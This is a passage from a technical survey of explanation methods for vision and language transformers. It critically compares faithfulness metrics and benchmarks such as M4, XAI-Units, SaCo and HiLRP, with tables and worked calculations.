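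Dropping tokens removes the artificial pixels, but an input of 50 patches may still be unusual for a ViT trained only on complete images, which always have 196.

### When the test resembles the explainer

LIME's built-in advantage on deletion tests extends to MoRF and ABPC. M4 gives this as one reason for LIME's high scores on text, but notes that LIME was also among the best methods on other measures. Including a measure that deletes nothing, such as PScore, helps offset the advantage.

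*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to produce explanations that do well on faithfulness metrics. The training objective includes the correlation between the summed scores of a set of input parts and the effect of removing that set. The network also learns from other explainers' maps, excluding those with poor metric scores. It had the highest overall score across ten metrics, as expected, since it was trained to do well on them.

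Guo and colleagues argue that one ideal set of scores would be best on all ten metrics. Their proof relies on scores that rank every set of parts by its effect. No such non-negative scores exist for "not at all funny", because removing "not" lowers the output by 0.6, while removing both "not" and "funny" lowers it by only 0.4. No ranking of the phrase's four words is best on both MoRF and LeRF.

### Randomising the model's weights

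Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check in 2018 that needs no deletion. It replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and computes the heat map again. If the map barely changes, it cannot describe what the model learned. Attention rollout fails a version of this check that randomises only the output layer.

Passing a weight randomisation test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a map can depend on the weights and still describe them badly. In *Explainability and Evaluation of Vision Transformers* (Stassin, Corduant and colleagues, 2023), a map of random numbers did best on this test. Such a map changes completely on every run, and the test measures only how much the map changes.

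### How little the metrics agree

In a study published in *Electronics*, Stassin and colleagues set out to rank 13 explainers for vision transformers, including GA and both variants of BT. They ran each one on ViT-Base with 2,000 ImageNet photographs and scored the resulting maps with 14 metrics. Six metrics measured faithfulness, and the rest measured how concise the maps were, how stable they were under small changes to the image, and how they responded to a change of weights or class.

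Only two of the 14 metrics produced similar rankings. They measure the average and the maximum change in a map when the image changes slightly, which is stability rather than faithfulness. The six faithfulness metrics all gave the random map a low score, so they could be used to detect a worthless explanation, but they ranked the other explanations differently. M4 also found that its own metrics were only partly correlated.

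Results varied greatly from one photograph to another. On faithfulness correlation, one variant of BT beat the other on at most 54% of the images. With 2,000 images that is more than chance, but it hardly helps predict which map is better for a given photograph. On a measure of conciseness, by contrast, the difference between Transformer Attribution and RISE, a method based on random masks, went the same way on 98% of the images.

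The study has weaknesses. It covers one model, which classified only 72% of these photographs correctly, and its attributions explain the labelled class even where the model predicted another. It also describes two similar deletion metrics in opposite ways. Both remove the highest-scoring pixels first and record the area under the output curve, but a high area is described as good for one and bad for the other. If the rankings follow that description, these two metrics would appear to disagree even where they agree. This could not explain the disagreement among the other four metrics.

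Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that faithfulness measures should be expected to disagree. They prove that three common measures, infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can each reverse the others' rankings. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output when the highest-ranked parts are removed, so a larger drop is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those parts are kept, so a smaller drop is better.

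Comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank P and Q in opposite orders on the four-word review. The top two words are "not" and "funny" for P, and "not" and "all" for Q. Removing the top two words lowers the output by 0.4 for P and 0.6 for Q, so Q has better comprehensiveness. Keeping only those words leaves the output unchanged for P and lowers it by 0.4 for Q, so P has better sufficiency.

Shanklin and colleagues think neither result is a measurement error. A heat map does not specify whether its top words are enough for the prediction or whether the prediction would fail without them, which are different claims. They recommend choosing the metric that matches what the user will take the explanation to mean. This is sound advice for someone with a definite purpose, such as a bank that must give reasons for refusing a loan, but it is less helpful for a benchmark meant to produce one ranking for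 everybody.

### Models with known answers

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of the problem by using small, hand-built networks, each with one known behaviour, much as programmers use unit tests for software. The table gives the mean squared error between each method's scores and the reference scores, so lower is better. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values by adding features in random orders.

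| Behaviour of the network | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.179 | 0.470 | 0.055 |
| A category sets another feature's weight | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.073 |
| A value of zero matters | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
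| True if any input is true | 3.287 | 0.000 | 0.064 | 0.352 | 0.010 |

Every method handles the weighted sum, but none has the lowest error in every case. When one feature cancels another, a hidden unit and its gradient both drop to zero, so gradient methods assign no attribution to either feature. Kernel SHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same quantity, so the gap between them is probably due to estimation error.

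Researchers who build a network by hand know how it works, but they still have to define contribution before they can compute reference scores. Lee and colleagues compute the scores by setting inputs to a baseline value, usually zero. Another definition could divide the credit differently, as with $x_1x_2$.

One of their tests needs no such choice. Some features add the same amount to every class's logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so their correct score is zero. DeepLIFT, an older explainer that compares each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline, had an average error of 62.9 on this test. Lee and colleagues traced the error to Captum, a widely used library, which applied a normalisation step to the probabilities, although DeepLIFT's designers had intended it for the logits. Applying the step to the logits reduced the error to zero. A deletion test might have given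 DeepLIFT a poor score without revealing that the code was at fault.

They also fine-tuned a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. In the version that responds most reliably, removing one word at a time put all the credit on the trigger, for a score of 1.00. Shapley sampling scored 0.67, LIME 0.37, Kernel SHAP 0.14 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. Removing one word at a time works best when a single word determines the response, because no redundant word can keep the response the same after that word is removed.

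For images, Lee and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a ViT to recognise shapes on varied backgrounds. Gradient methods placed about 95% of their attribution inside the shape for the convolutional network, but only about 70% for the ViT. Lee and colleagues suggest that the ViT attends more freely to distant patches. The explainers could equally be inaccurate, and the test cannot distinguish between these possibilities because these two networks learned their own rules. None of these experiments included GA or BT.

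## The M4 benchmark: GA and BT against LIME, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad

The original tests of GA did not include LIME, Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad. M4, published at NeurIPS 2023, compares all three with GA and both variants of BT. It also uses several transformers of different sizes, so it can show whether an explainer that outperforms the others on one model also does so on other models.

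### Models, data and explainers

For images, Li and colleagues used 5,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, five per class. They tested nine classifiers, of which five are convolutional networks (VGG16, MobileNet-V3 and three ResNets) and four are vision transformers (the small, base and large versions of ViT, and a base-sized ViT pretrained as a masked autoencoder, or MAE).

For text, Li and colleagues used a dataset of film reviews, on which they fine-tuned five language encoders (BERT-base, BERT-large, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and ERNIE 2.0) to classify each review as positive or negative. They used the image classifiers as published, except for SynScore, the test with planted patches, where they trained new models on ten photographs per class.

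Both datasets have public labels that mark the objects in the pictures or the phrases that justify a review's rating. M4 doesn't use them, because agreement with such labels would measure plausibility.

M4 applies Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad to every model, Grad-CAM only to the convolutional networks, and GA and BT only to the transformers. Li and colleagues report LIME results only for text. Their image version of LIME groups pixels into super-pixels to save computation, and they thought this would make the comparison unfair. On vision transformers, the benchmark therefore compares GA and BT with only two older explainers, both based on gradients.

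### How M4 combines five metrics

No explainer did best on all five metrics, so Li and colleagues combined them into one score:

$$S = z(\mathrm{MoRF}) + z(\mathrm{ABPC}) + z(\mathrm{PScore}) - z(\mathrm{INFD}) + z(\mathrm{SynScore})$$

For each metric and model, $z$ is an explainer's result minus the mean over the explainers, divided by their standard deviation. Infidelity has a minus sign because lower is better. A score of zero means an explainer was average among those tested on that model. A score of −5 means it did much worse than the others, but it could still be far better than a random map.

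The raw scores for ResNet-50 let us follow the calculation. The table gives the standardised scores, with the sign of infidelity already reversed.

| Metric | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF | −1.41 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| ABPC | 1.40 | −0.54 | −0.87 |
| PScore | 1.33 | −1.08 | −0.24 |
| Infidelity | −1.36 | 0.33 | 1.02 |
| SynScore | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Sum | 1.19 | −0.47 | −0.72 |

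The published sums are 1.2, −0.54 and −0.67, which match the calculation apart from rounding. Grad-CAM ranks first only because of SynScore, where the raw scores were 1.000, 0.999 and 0.998. Without that metric, SmoothGrad would lead with 0.50, ahead of Grad-CAM at −0.04. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a negligible difference on one metric as much weight as a large difference on another.

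This problem is probably smaller on the vision transformers, because Li and colleagues found that SynScore varied more between explainers there than on the ResNets.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth et al., 2024) criticises the common practice of averaging normalised scores over a few metrics, and cites M4 as an example. One outlying metric can decide the result, and the average hides disagreement between the metrics. The paper recommends using more metrics, ranking the explainers on each one, and reporting how much the ranks vary.

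Averaging ranks would not solve the problem on ResNet-50. Grad-CAM would still come first, with an average rank of 1.8 against 2.0 and 2.2 for the other two methods, because a difference of 0.001 counts as a full place. Reporting the spread across metrics would help, since Grad-CAM ranks first on three and last on two.

Klein and colleagues also found that metrics disagree especially strongly about attention-based explainers. They tested raw attention, rollout and Transformer Attribution on images with 11 faithfulness metrics. For each explainer, the metrics agreed significantly more than random rankings would in only 17% of cases, compared with an average of 44% across all explainers. The test did not include GA or BT, but both use the same attention maps, so their ranking in M4 may also depend heavily on which metrics the benchmark includes.

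### Which metrics agree

Li and colleagues calculated the correlation between each pair of metrics over all combinations of model and explainer. A negative correlation with infidelity means agreement.

| | MoRF | ABPC | PScore | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABPC | 0.29 | | | |
| PScore | −0.01 | 0.58 | | |
| Infidelity | −0.06 | −0.44 | −0.59 | |
| SynScore | 0.31 | 0.37 | −0.08 | 0.17 |

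ABPC, PScore and infidelity agree moderately well, even though only PScore leaves the input unaltered. This is some evidence that the three measure something in common. Because they agree, an explainer that does well on one will tend to do well on the other two, and together they make up three of the five terms in the combined score.

MoRF correlates only weakly with ABPC, although both are deletion metrics and ABPC is calculated partly from MoRF. Li and colleagues say this is because ABPC also takes into account the least important parts, and they recommend giving ABPC more weight when the aim is to filter out irrelevant features.

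These correlations almost certainly describe only the image tests. The p-values for the two strongest, 0.00024 and 0.00019, fit a sample of 35, which is the number of image combinations (three explainers on each of five convolutional networks and five on each of four vision transformers). Including the 30 text combinations would have made the p-values far smaller.

The correlations also mix differences between explainers with differences between models. A classifier that has a high ABPC and a high PScore with every explainer raises the correlation, but this doesn't show that the two metrics rank explainers similarly.

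### Results on the nine transformers

The table gives the combined scores from Li and colleagues for all the transformers. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Model | BT/H | BT/T | GA | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 3.0 | 2.8 | −0.74 | −2.7 | −2.3 | – |
| ViT-B | 2.6 | 1.9 | −1.8 | −1.9 | −0.79 | – |
| ViT-L | 1.7 | 2.0 | −4.8 | 0.87 | 0.28 | – |
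| ViT-B, MAE | 4.9 | 4.8 | −5.7 | −3.1 | −0.99 | – |
| DistilBERT | 1.9 | 2.8 | 0.10 | −0.69 | −5.1 | 1.0 |
| BERT-base | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.54 | 2.0 | −5.6 | 0.30 |
| BERT-large | −0.94 | −0.46 | 1.5 | 0.49 | −4.1 | 3.5 |
| ERNIE 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.78 | −1.2 | 1.0 | −3.7 | 1.9 |
| RoBERTa | −0.06 | 0.48 | −0.41 | 2.9 | −2.5 | −0.42 |

On images, the two BT variants rank first and second on all four models. The result is most convincing on MAE, where their combined score is 9.7. Any two of the five explainers can gain at most 2.45 combined from one metric, so the BT variants' combined result must be above average on at least four of the five metrics. On ViT-S, it must be above average on at least three. On ViT-B and ViT-L, their lead could come from just two.

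GA does poorly on images. It beats both gradient methods on ViT-S, but falls behind SmoothGrad on ViT-B and comes last on ViT-L and MAE. Li and colleagues warn that researchers usually develop attribution methods on ViT-B or BERT-base, and that some methods may work especially well on those models. Chefer and colleagues ran their own ImageNet test on ViT-Base, so this could partly explain GA's results.

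The size of GA's deficit is still surprising, because GA clearly beat Integrated Gradients in the deletion tests that Mehri and colleagues ran on vision transformers. M4 includes metrics other than deletion, which may explain some of the contradiction. M4's version of GA may also have differed from the original.

No method leads on all five text models. BT leads on DistilBERT, Integrated Gradients on BERT-base and RoBERTa, and LIME on BERT-large and ERNIE. Averaged over the five models, LIME scores 1.26, Integrated Gradients 1.14, BT/T 1.02, BT/H 0.68, GA 0.11 and SmoothGrad −4.2.

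The order of the top methods depends on a single model, BERT-large. Without it, BT/T leads with 1.39, followed by Integrated Gradients with 1.30 and BT/H with 1.09, while LIME falls to 0.70. These differences are too small to justify choosing one of these methods over another for a new language model.

SmoothGrad is clearly the worst on text. Li and colleagues suggest this is because it adds noise to the word embeddings, and the right amount is hard to find. Its low score may therefore be due more to the settings than to the method. On images, SmoothGrad beat Integrated Gradients on three of the four vision transformers, so the ranking of the older explainers also changes with the type of input.

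### Is BT generally the most faithful?

Li and colleagues conclude that BT is generally more faithful than the other methods on both vision and language transformers. They say it ranked first in most cases, though not on BERT-large.

That conclusion holds for the vision transformers but not for text. BT leads on five of the nine models, four of them vision transformers. It does worst on BERT-large and also loses on BERT-base, ERNIE and RoBERTa.

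Leaving LIME out of the text results would change this only slightly. BT/H would probably lead on ERNIE, by 1.3 to 1.0, GA would lead on BERT-large, and Integrated Gradients would keep its two wins.

LIME's results should be discounted somewhat because it resembles the deletion metrics, which carry more weight on text than the five-part formula suggests. Li and colleagues describe the training for SynScore only for images, and their chart of metric variation on language models shows only MoRF, ABPC and PScore. The text scores therefore probably use only these three metrics, two of which delete words.

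M4 also excluded PScore on RoBERTa, because the model splits words differently from the others and its maps can't be averaged with theirs. That apparently leaves only the two deletion metrics, which should suit LIME best because it resembles the deletion test. Yet LIME scored −0.42, its worst result, while Integrated Gradients scored 2.9.

Li and colleagues suggest that BT does well because it closely approximates what a transformer computes. M4 can't confirm this because it compares whole methods. BT differs from GA both in its forward map and in averaging gradients over scaled copies of the input, and either difference could be responsible. GA also uses the attention maps and their gradients, so its results on ViT-L and MAE show that using them isn't enough to beat the older explainers.

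### Choices that may favour BT

Jiamin Chen, Xuhong Li and Haoyi Xiong helped create both M4 and BT (Chen et al.). Li and Xiong also worked on InterpretDL, the library that supplied the explainers, and on the consensus idea behind PScore. The people who chose the metrics and settings therefore knew BT better than they knew its competitors. This doesn't make the results wrong, but an independent replication would be valuable, and the code is public.

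PScore may favor BT over the gradient methods on images. It compares each map with an average across models, including the one being explained. That average can cover all nine image models for the gradient methods but at most four for BT, which can't run on the five convolutional networks. A model's own map can therefore count for more in BT's average.

A smaller group of models raises the score even if their maps agree no more closely. If an explainer's maps for $n$ models are orthogonal and have equal length, the cosine between one map and the average of all $n$ is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.33 for nine models and 0.50 for four. Three of the four vision transformers are also the same design in different sizes, so their maps may resemble one another more than they resemble those of a convolutional network.

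If the consensus for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad covered all nine models, their test was harder than BT's. But GA had the same advantage as BT, so this cannot explain the gap between GA and BT.

The comparison also includes two variants of BT, which gives BT two chances to come first. On the vision transformers, though, both variants beat every other method, so BT's lead there doesn't depend on picking the better one. Including the second variant changes the standard deviations too, which can put BT at a disadvantage.

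Counting BT twice is a flaw in the design, but it did not necessarily help BT, because entering a method twice can lower its combined score. For example, suppose we compare three methods on two metrics. Method A scores 1 on the first metric, method B scores 1 on the second, and all other scores are 0. After standardising, A and B tie with a combined score of 0.71. If we enter A twice, its combined score falls to 0.42 and B's rises to 0.73, because a high score becomes less unusual on the first metric and more unusual on the second.

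Li and colleagues also acknowledge that M4 leaves out Shapley-based methods, LRP and attention rollout, and that sentiment classification is its only language task. On images, BT thus leads GA and two gradient methods, but this doesn't show that it would beat occlusion, SHAP or a version of LRP adapted to transformers.

### Which version of GA did M4 test?

The modified GA in InterpretDL, which averages over the heads before multiplying, can remove a token from the map entirely. Suppose that [CLS] attends to a token in two heads:

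| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Gradient | 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Product | 0.4 | −0.09 | 0.155 |
| Product with negatives set to zero | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |

The published formula gives the token a score of 0.2. The library multiplies the mean attention of 0.45 by the mean gradient of −0.2, gets −0.09, and sets the score to zero, even though the head that attends to the token most uses it to support the class.

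The difference isn't only a matter of when to remove negative values. For any token, the mean product over the heads is

$$\mathbb{E}_h[A\,\nabla A] = \mathbb{E}_h[A]\;\mathbb{E}_h[\nabla A] + \mathrm{Cov}_h(A, \nabla A)$$

In the example, this is 0.155 = −0.09 + 0.245. The library's version keeps the first term, −0.09, and drops the covariance, 0.245. The covariance is large when the heads that attend to a token are also the ones where that attention raises the class score.

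It is unclear whether M4 used InterpretDL's version of GA. Li and colleagues say they implemented the attribution methods using InterpretDL. holyseven's description of the benchmark's code, *Reproducible Source Codes for the M^4 XAI Benchmark*, also names that library and lists separate scripts for computing the image and text explanations. Neither source specifies the order of operations in GA. The scripts could have called the library's standard version or a different one, and the library may have changed since the experiments.

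GA's low scores on images are therefore weak evidence against the method Chefer and colleagues published. The formulas alone don't determine how large the covariance is in a trained model, but running both versions on ViT-L and MAE would show how much the order of operations matters.

The choice of blocks is also uncertain. InterpretDL's default for text starts at the twelfth block, which causes an error on models with fewer blocks. DistilBERT has only six, so if M4 used this code, it must have changed the setting for at least that model.

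With the default setting, GA and BT would use only the last of BERT-base's 12 blocks, but the last 13 of BERT-large's 24. BT/T leads GA on BERT-base (1.5 to 0.54) but trails it on BERT-large (−0.46 to 1.5). If M4 kept the default for both models, this reversal may come from the number of blocks used rather than the size of the model.

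## Comparisons on vision transformers

In M4, BT beat two older explainers on four vision transformers, while GA lost to at least one of them on three of the four. Other comparisons cover more of the older explainers, including Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, but none includes BT. Two of these, both from 2024, include GA. The rest don't, though some include related methods such as attention rollout, Transformer Attribution and AttnLRP.

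Plain vision transformers, such as ViT and DeiT, keep the same number of tokens from block to block, let every token attend to every other, and usually classify from the [CLS] token. Swin and many newer designs do not follow this structure, and most attention-based explainers cannot run on them.

### Plain models in the 2026 benchmarks

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) compared 13 explainers on ResNet-50 and seven vision transformers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The team tested no method of its own, although its lead author published one a month later. Only two of the explainers, rollout and AttnLRP, were made for transformers, and the team ran both only on ViT-Base.

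The table gives results for that model. For the faithfulness estimate, Nishankar and colleagues hid 448 pixels at a time and correlated the pixels' scores with the changes in the output, so a higher estimate is better. Instability measures how much the heat map changes when the photograph changes slightly, so a lower value is better. GradientSHAP approximates SHAP by averaging gradients at points between the input and a set of baselines.

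| Method | Faithfulness estimate | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| RISE (random masks) | 0.089 | 0.19 |
| Occlusion | 0.079 | 1.00 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.025 | 1.42 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.016 | 1.11 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.013 | 1.94 |
| AttnLRP | −0.025 | 0.93 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.034 | 0.70 |
| LIME | −0.051 | 1.68 |
| Attention rollout | −0.120 | 0.09 |

Rollout has the lowest faithfulness estimate of the 13 methods and the most stable maps. Stability is not evidence of faithfulness, since a map that never changed would be perfectly stable. AttnLRP has a lower faithfulness estimate than Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, but these estimates are correlations, and all of them are close to zero. Their differences across the eight models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

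The benchmark also took the absolute value of every score before testing, so evidence against the class counted as evidence for it. This can hurt AttnLRP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, but not rollout or Grad-CAM, whose scores are never negative.

A second measure, faithfulness correlation, did not distinguish the methods. Every average fell between −0.072 and 0.085, while results for single photographs had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25. Nishankar and colleagues computed each photograph's correlation over 20 random sets of pixels. If the scores were unrelated to the output, these correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.23, so their results look like noise.

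The near-zero results are probably due to the small size of the sets. Each contained 224 of the photograph's 50,176 pixels, or 0.4%, which is too few to affect most predictions. When Šula replaced sets of 20 whole patches, GA had a faithfulness correlation of 0.31 on ImageNet, and the measure distinguished between methods. The near-zero results are therefore evidence against using 224-pixel sets rather than against the explainers.

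Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared 11 explainers on ResNet-50, ViT-Base and CLIP in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, a CVPR 2026 workshop paper. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten sets of medical images. They tested no method of their own, but they also tested no attention-based method, so their results rank only the older explainers and their variants.

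For ViT-Base on ImageNet, Grad-CAM did best when pixels were revealed from most to least relevant, with an area under the curve of 0.525, compared with 0.404 for Integrated Gradients and 0.354 for occlusion. When pixels were deleted in the same order, where a lower area is better, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients almost tied at 0.138 and 0.143. Guided Integrated Gradients, which chooses its path from the baseline to the input adaptively, did much better at 0.068.

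Kowsar and colleagues averaged each method's rank over six metrics. In their supplement, Grad-CAM and a combination of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad tie for first on ImageNet, with an average rank of 3.33. But two of the six metrics have identical means and standard deviations in every row, although one should measure the model's confidence and the other whether its prediction is correct, so the average apparently includes one result twice. Counting that result once puts the combination ahead, at about 3.5 against 3.8 for Grad-CAM. The main paper's table lists Grad-CAM's average on the same test as 2.17, so the exact gap between the two methods is uncertain.

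Across all the datasets, Grad-CAM ranked first on ViT-Base, but on CLIP it ranked second to occlusion. Kowsar and colleagues describe both models as having the same architecture with 32-pixel patches, so they attribute the difference to training, since CLIP learns to match images with text. However, their supplement lists a ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches for ImageNet, so patch size could also contribute.

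### Models that merge patches and restrict attention

Swin computes attention only within small windows of the image and shifts the windows between blocks. It also merges each 2×2 square of patches into one token at several points in the network. PVT merges patches too, and shortens the lists of keys and values before attention. MaxViT alternates between attention within local blocks and attention across a coarse grid, and EfficientViT replaces softmax attention with a linear version.

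None of these models has a [CLS] token, but if the classifier averages its final tokens, GA can average their rows in the relevance map instead, as InterpretDL does for one type of ViT. Token merging is harder to handle. With an image of 224 by 224 pixels, Swin has 196 tokens before its last merge and 49 afterwards. GA's update would have to multiply a 49-by-49 attention map by a relevance map with 196 rows, which is impossible without an extra rule for merging.

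In September, Nishankar and colleagues published HiLRP, a version of LRP for such models. It sorts a network's operations into four types: linear maps, products of two quantities that both depend on the input, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements of tokens. Merging is a linear map, because the model joins four token vectors end to end and multiplies the result by a learned matrix. Splitting an image into windows only rearranges tokens, so the relevance moves with them unchanged.

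In attention, HiLRP treats the weights as constants, as CP-LRP does. For linear maps, it uses the rule

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\,R_j$$

where $w_{ij}^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With $\gamma = 0$, this is LRP's basic rule. If two inputs of 1 have weights of 2 and −1 and the output's relevance is 1, the basic rule gives them 2 and −1. HiLRP's usual setting of 0.25 gives them 1.67 and −0.67, which makes the map less noisy but favours positive evidence.

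The HiLRP paper compares the method with 14 others on ten architectures, mainly using the Pointing Game, which counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls on the object. A random pixel succeeds about 61% of the time because the objects are large and central. In the table, "attention-gradient" is a method from the same family as GA.

| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | Swin | PVT | MaxViT | EfficientViT-B2 |
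|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.64 | 0.48 | – | – | – | – |
| Attention-gradient | 0.74 | 0.86 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| LIME | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| HiLRP | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

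In the Pointing Game, the attention-gradient method beats Integrated Gradients on the two plain models but trails Grad-CAM and LIME. It cannot run on the other models. However, the Pointing Game measures plausibility, not faithfulness, and even a fixed bright spot in the middle of the image scores very well on it.

Nishankar and colleagues conclude that no earlier method is reliable on every family of vision transformers, and that HiLRP has the highest average and the smallest spread. Their table supports only the claim about the average. Over all eight transformers, HiLRP averages 0.91 and ranges from 0.70 to 0.98, while LIME averages 0.86 and ranges from 0.80 to 0.90. LIME is therefore more consistent, and its lowest score is higher.

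Small differences in these scores mean little. *HiLRP* reports using 100 photographs for the full comparison, but *Does Explainability Transfer?*, which contains most of the same figures, reports 1,000. All 33 scores for PVT, MobileViT and the smaller EfficientViT in the August table are multiples of 0.02, which is what a sample of 50 photographs would produce and would be very unlikely with 1,000. GradientSHAP's score on the smaller EfficientViT also fell from 0.86 in August to 0.64 in September.

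The August benchmark used the Pointing Game to measure how well rankings carry over from one model to another. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and it was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT. Small samples may explain some of this disagreement, but Grad-CAM's fall from 0.98 on ResNet-50 to 0.55 on EfficientViT is too large to explain that way.

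A stricter version of the test measures the share of the heat map's total that lies inside the object's outline. On Swin, Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on the original test but only 0.51 on this one, and no method exceeded 0.60 on any model. A random map would score 0.18. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues ran this version only for gradient methods and the Grad-CAM family.

Conservation and agreement with Shapley values are closer to faithfulness than either version. With AttnLRP, the relevance that reached the pixels added up to 3.08 times the output on Swin and to zero on PVT, MaxViT and both sizes of EfficientViT. With HiLRP, it added up to between 0.13 and 0.77 times the output. HiLRP is clearly better, but on four of the five models its total is still less than half the output.

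The other test estimated Shapley values for segments of 50 photographs and correlated them with each method's scores. On Swin, the correlation was 0.53 for HiLRP, 0.52 for Grad-CAM and 0.19 for Integrated Gradients. On EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention, it was 0.42 for HiLRP, 0.08 for Grad-CAM and 0.28 for Integrated Gradients. HiLRP therefore has a convincing advantage over Grad-CAM, an older explainer, on EfficientViT-B2 but not on Swin. The test did not include LIME or an attention-based method.

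### Earlier tests of GA on plain models

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) compared ten methods, including GA and several older explainers, in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*. They introduced SaCo, the metric Šula later used to test the gated version of GA. Most of the team also developed TokenTM, an extension of GA, but they did not include it in the comparison.

SaCo sorts an image's pixels by score and divides them into equal groups, usually ten. It replaces one group at a time with the image's average colour and records the drop in the predicted class's probability. With $s_i$ for the summed scores of group $i$, numbered from the highest down, the result is

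$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)}$$

where $\sigma_{ij}$ is 1 if removing group $i$ lowers the probability at least as much as removing group $j$, and −1 otherwise. Suppose three groups have scores of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the probability by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group has the largest effect, as its score predicts, so its two pairs add 3 and 5. The other two groups are in the wrong order, which subtracts 2. The result is 6/10 = 0.6.

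SaCo is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for random scores. It removes each group separately, whereas an ordinary deletion test removes them cumulatively. Putting two groups in the wrong order lowers the result more when their scores are far apart. The table gives averages over ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B on ImageNet.

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
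| Transformer Attribution | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| AttCAT | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Raw attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |
| CP-LRP | 0.054 | 0.016 | −0.020 |
| Classic LRP | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

GA ranks first with every number of groups, but its score is still far from 1. AttCAT, which also uses attention and gradients, nearly matches it with 20 groups. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM do poorly, and the last two methods barely differ from random scores.

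Wu and colleagues also tested the two ideas that GA combines, tracing attention through all the blocks and using gradients. The last block's raw attention scored 0.184. Using all the blocks raised the score to 0.245, adding gradients instead raised it to 0.378, and doing both raised it to 0.456. Gradients therefore account for more of GA's improvement than tracing attention through the blocks does.

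Ordinary deletion tests on the same models gave different results. Integrated Gradients did best of all the methods on three measures when Wu and colleagues removed the most relevant pixels first, but worst when they removed the least relevant first. Random scores sometimes beat Transformer Attribution and AttCAT.

The size of the scored parts may explain these contradictions. Integrated Gradients scores single pixels, so its top tenth of pixels is scattered over the image. Removing scattered pixels can damage every patch at once, whether they rank high or low. GA scores whole patches, so removing its top tenth leaves most other patches intact. Deleting the most relevant pixels first would then favour Integrated Gradients. SaCo would favour GA, because groups of scattered pixels have similar effects and are harder to put in order.

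The LibraGrad experiments avoid much of this problem by covering whole patches for every method, and GA also beat Integrated Gradients in those experiments. GA's advantage over Integrated Gradients on plain models is therefore fairly well supported, despite the opposite result in M4 on ViT-L and MAE.

GA's advantage over Grad-CAM is less secure. In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) tested explainers on ViT-Base with 8-pixel patches, a second ViT-Base for bone X-rays, and EVA Large, a bigger and more accurate model. They removed patches by dropping the corresponding tokens. GA did worse than Grad-CAM on EVA Large, even though they regarded GA as the best earlier method for vision transformers.

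The main aim of one study was to improve how explainers combine layers. Methods built for text, such as GlobEnc and ALTI, did poorly on images, partly because they multiply small numbers over many layers. On ViT-Base, ALTI's scores were almost all zero and did worse than random ones. On EVA Large, ALTI worked well but GlobEnc's scores vanished. GA had no such problem on any of the three models.

DecompX has a different weakness. It doesn't multiply separate maps, but its heat maps became noisy when it started from the first few layers. SkipPLUS therefore runs an explainer several times, each time starting from a later layer, and adds up the results:

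$$\mathrm{SkipPLUS}(x) = \sum_{\ell=m}^{L-1} A(f_\ell, x_\ell)$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the set of token vectors that enter layer $\ell$, $f_\ell$ is the network from that layer on, and $A$ is any explainer. The layers are numbered from 0 to $L-1$ and $m$ is the middle one, so the method uses the last six layers of a 12-layer network. A variant called PLUS uses every layer.

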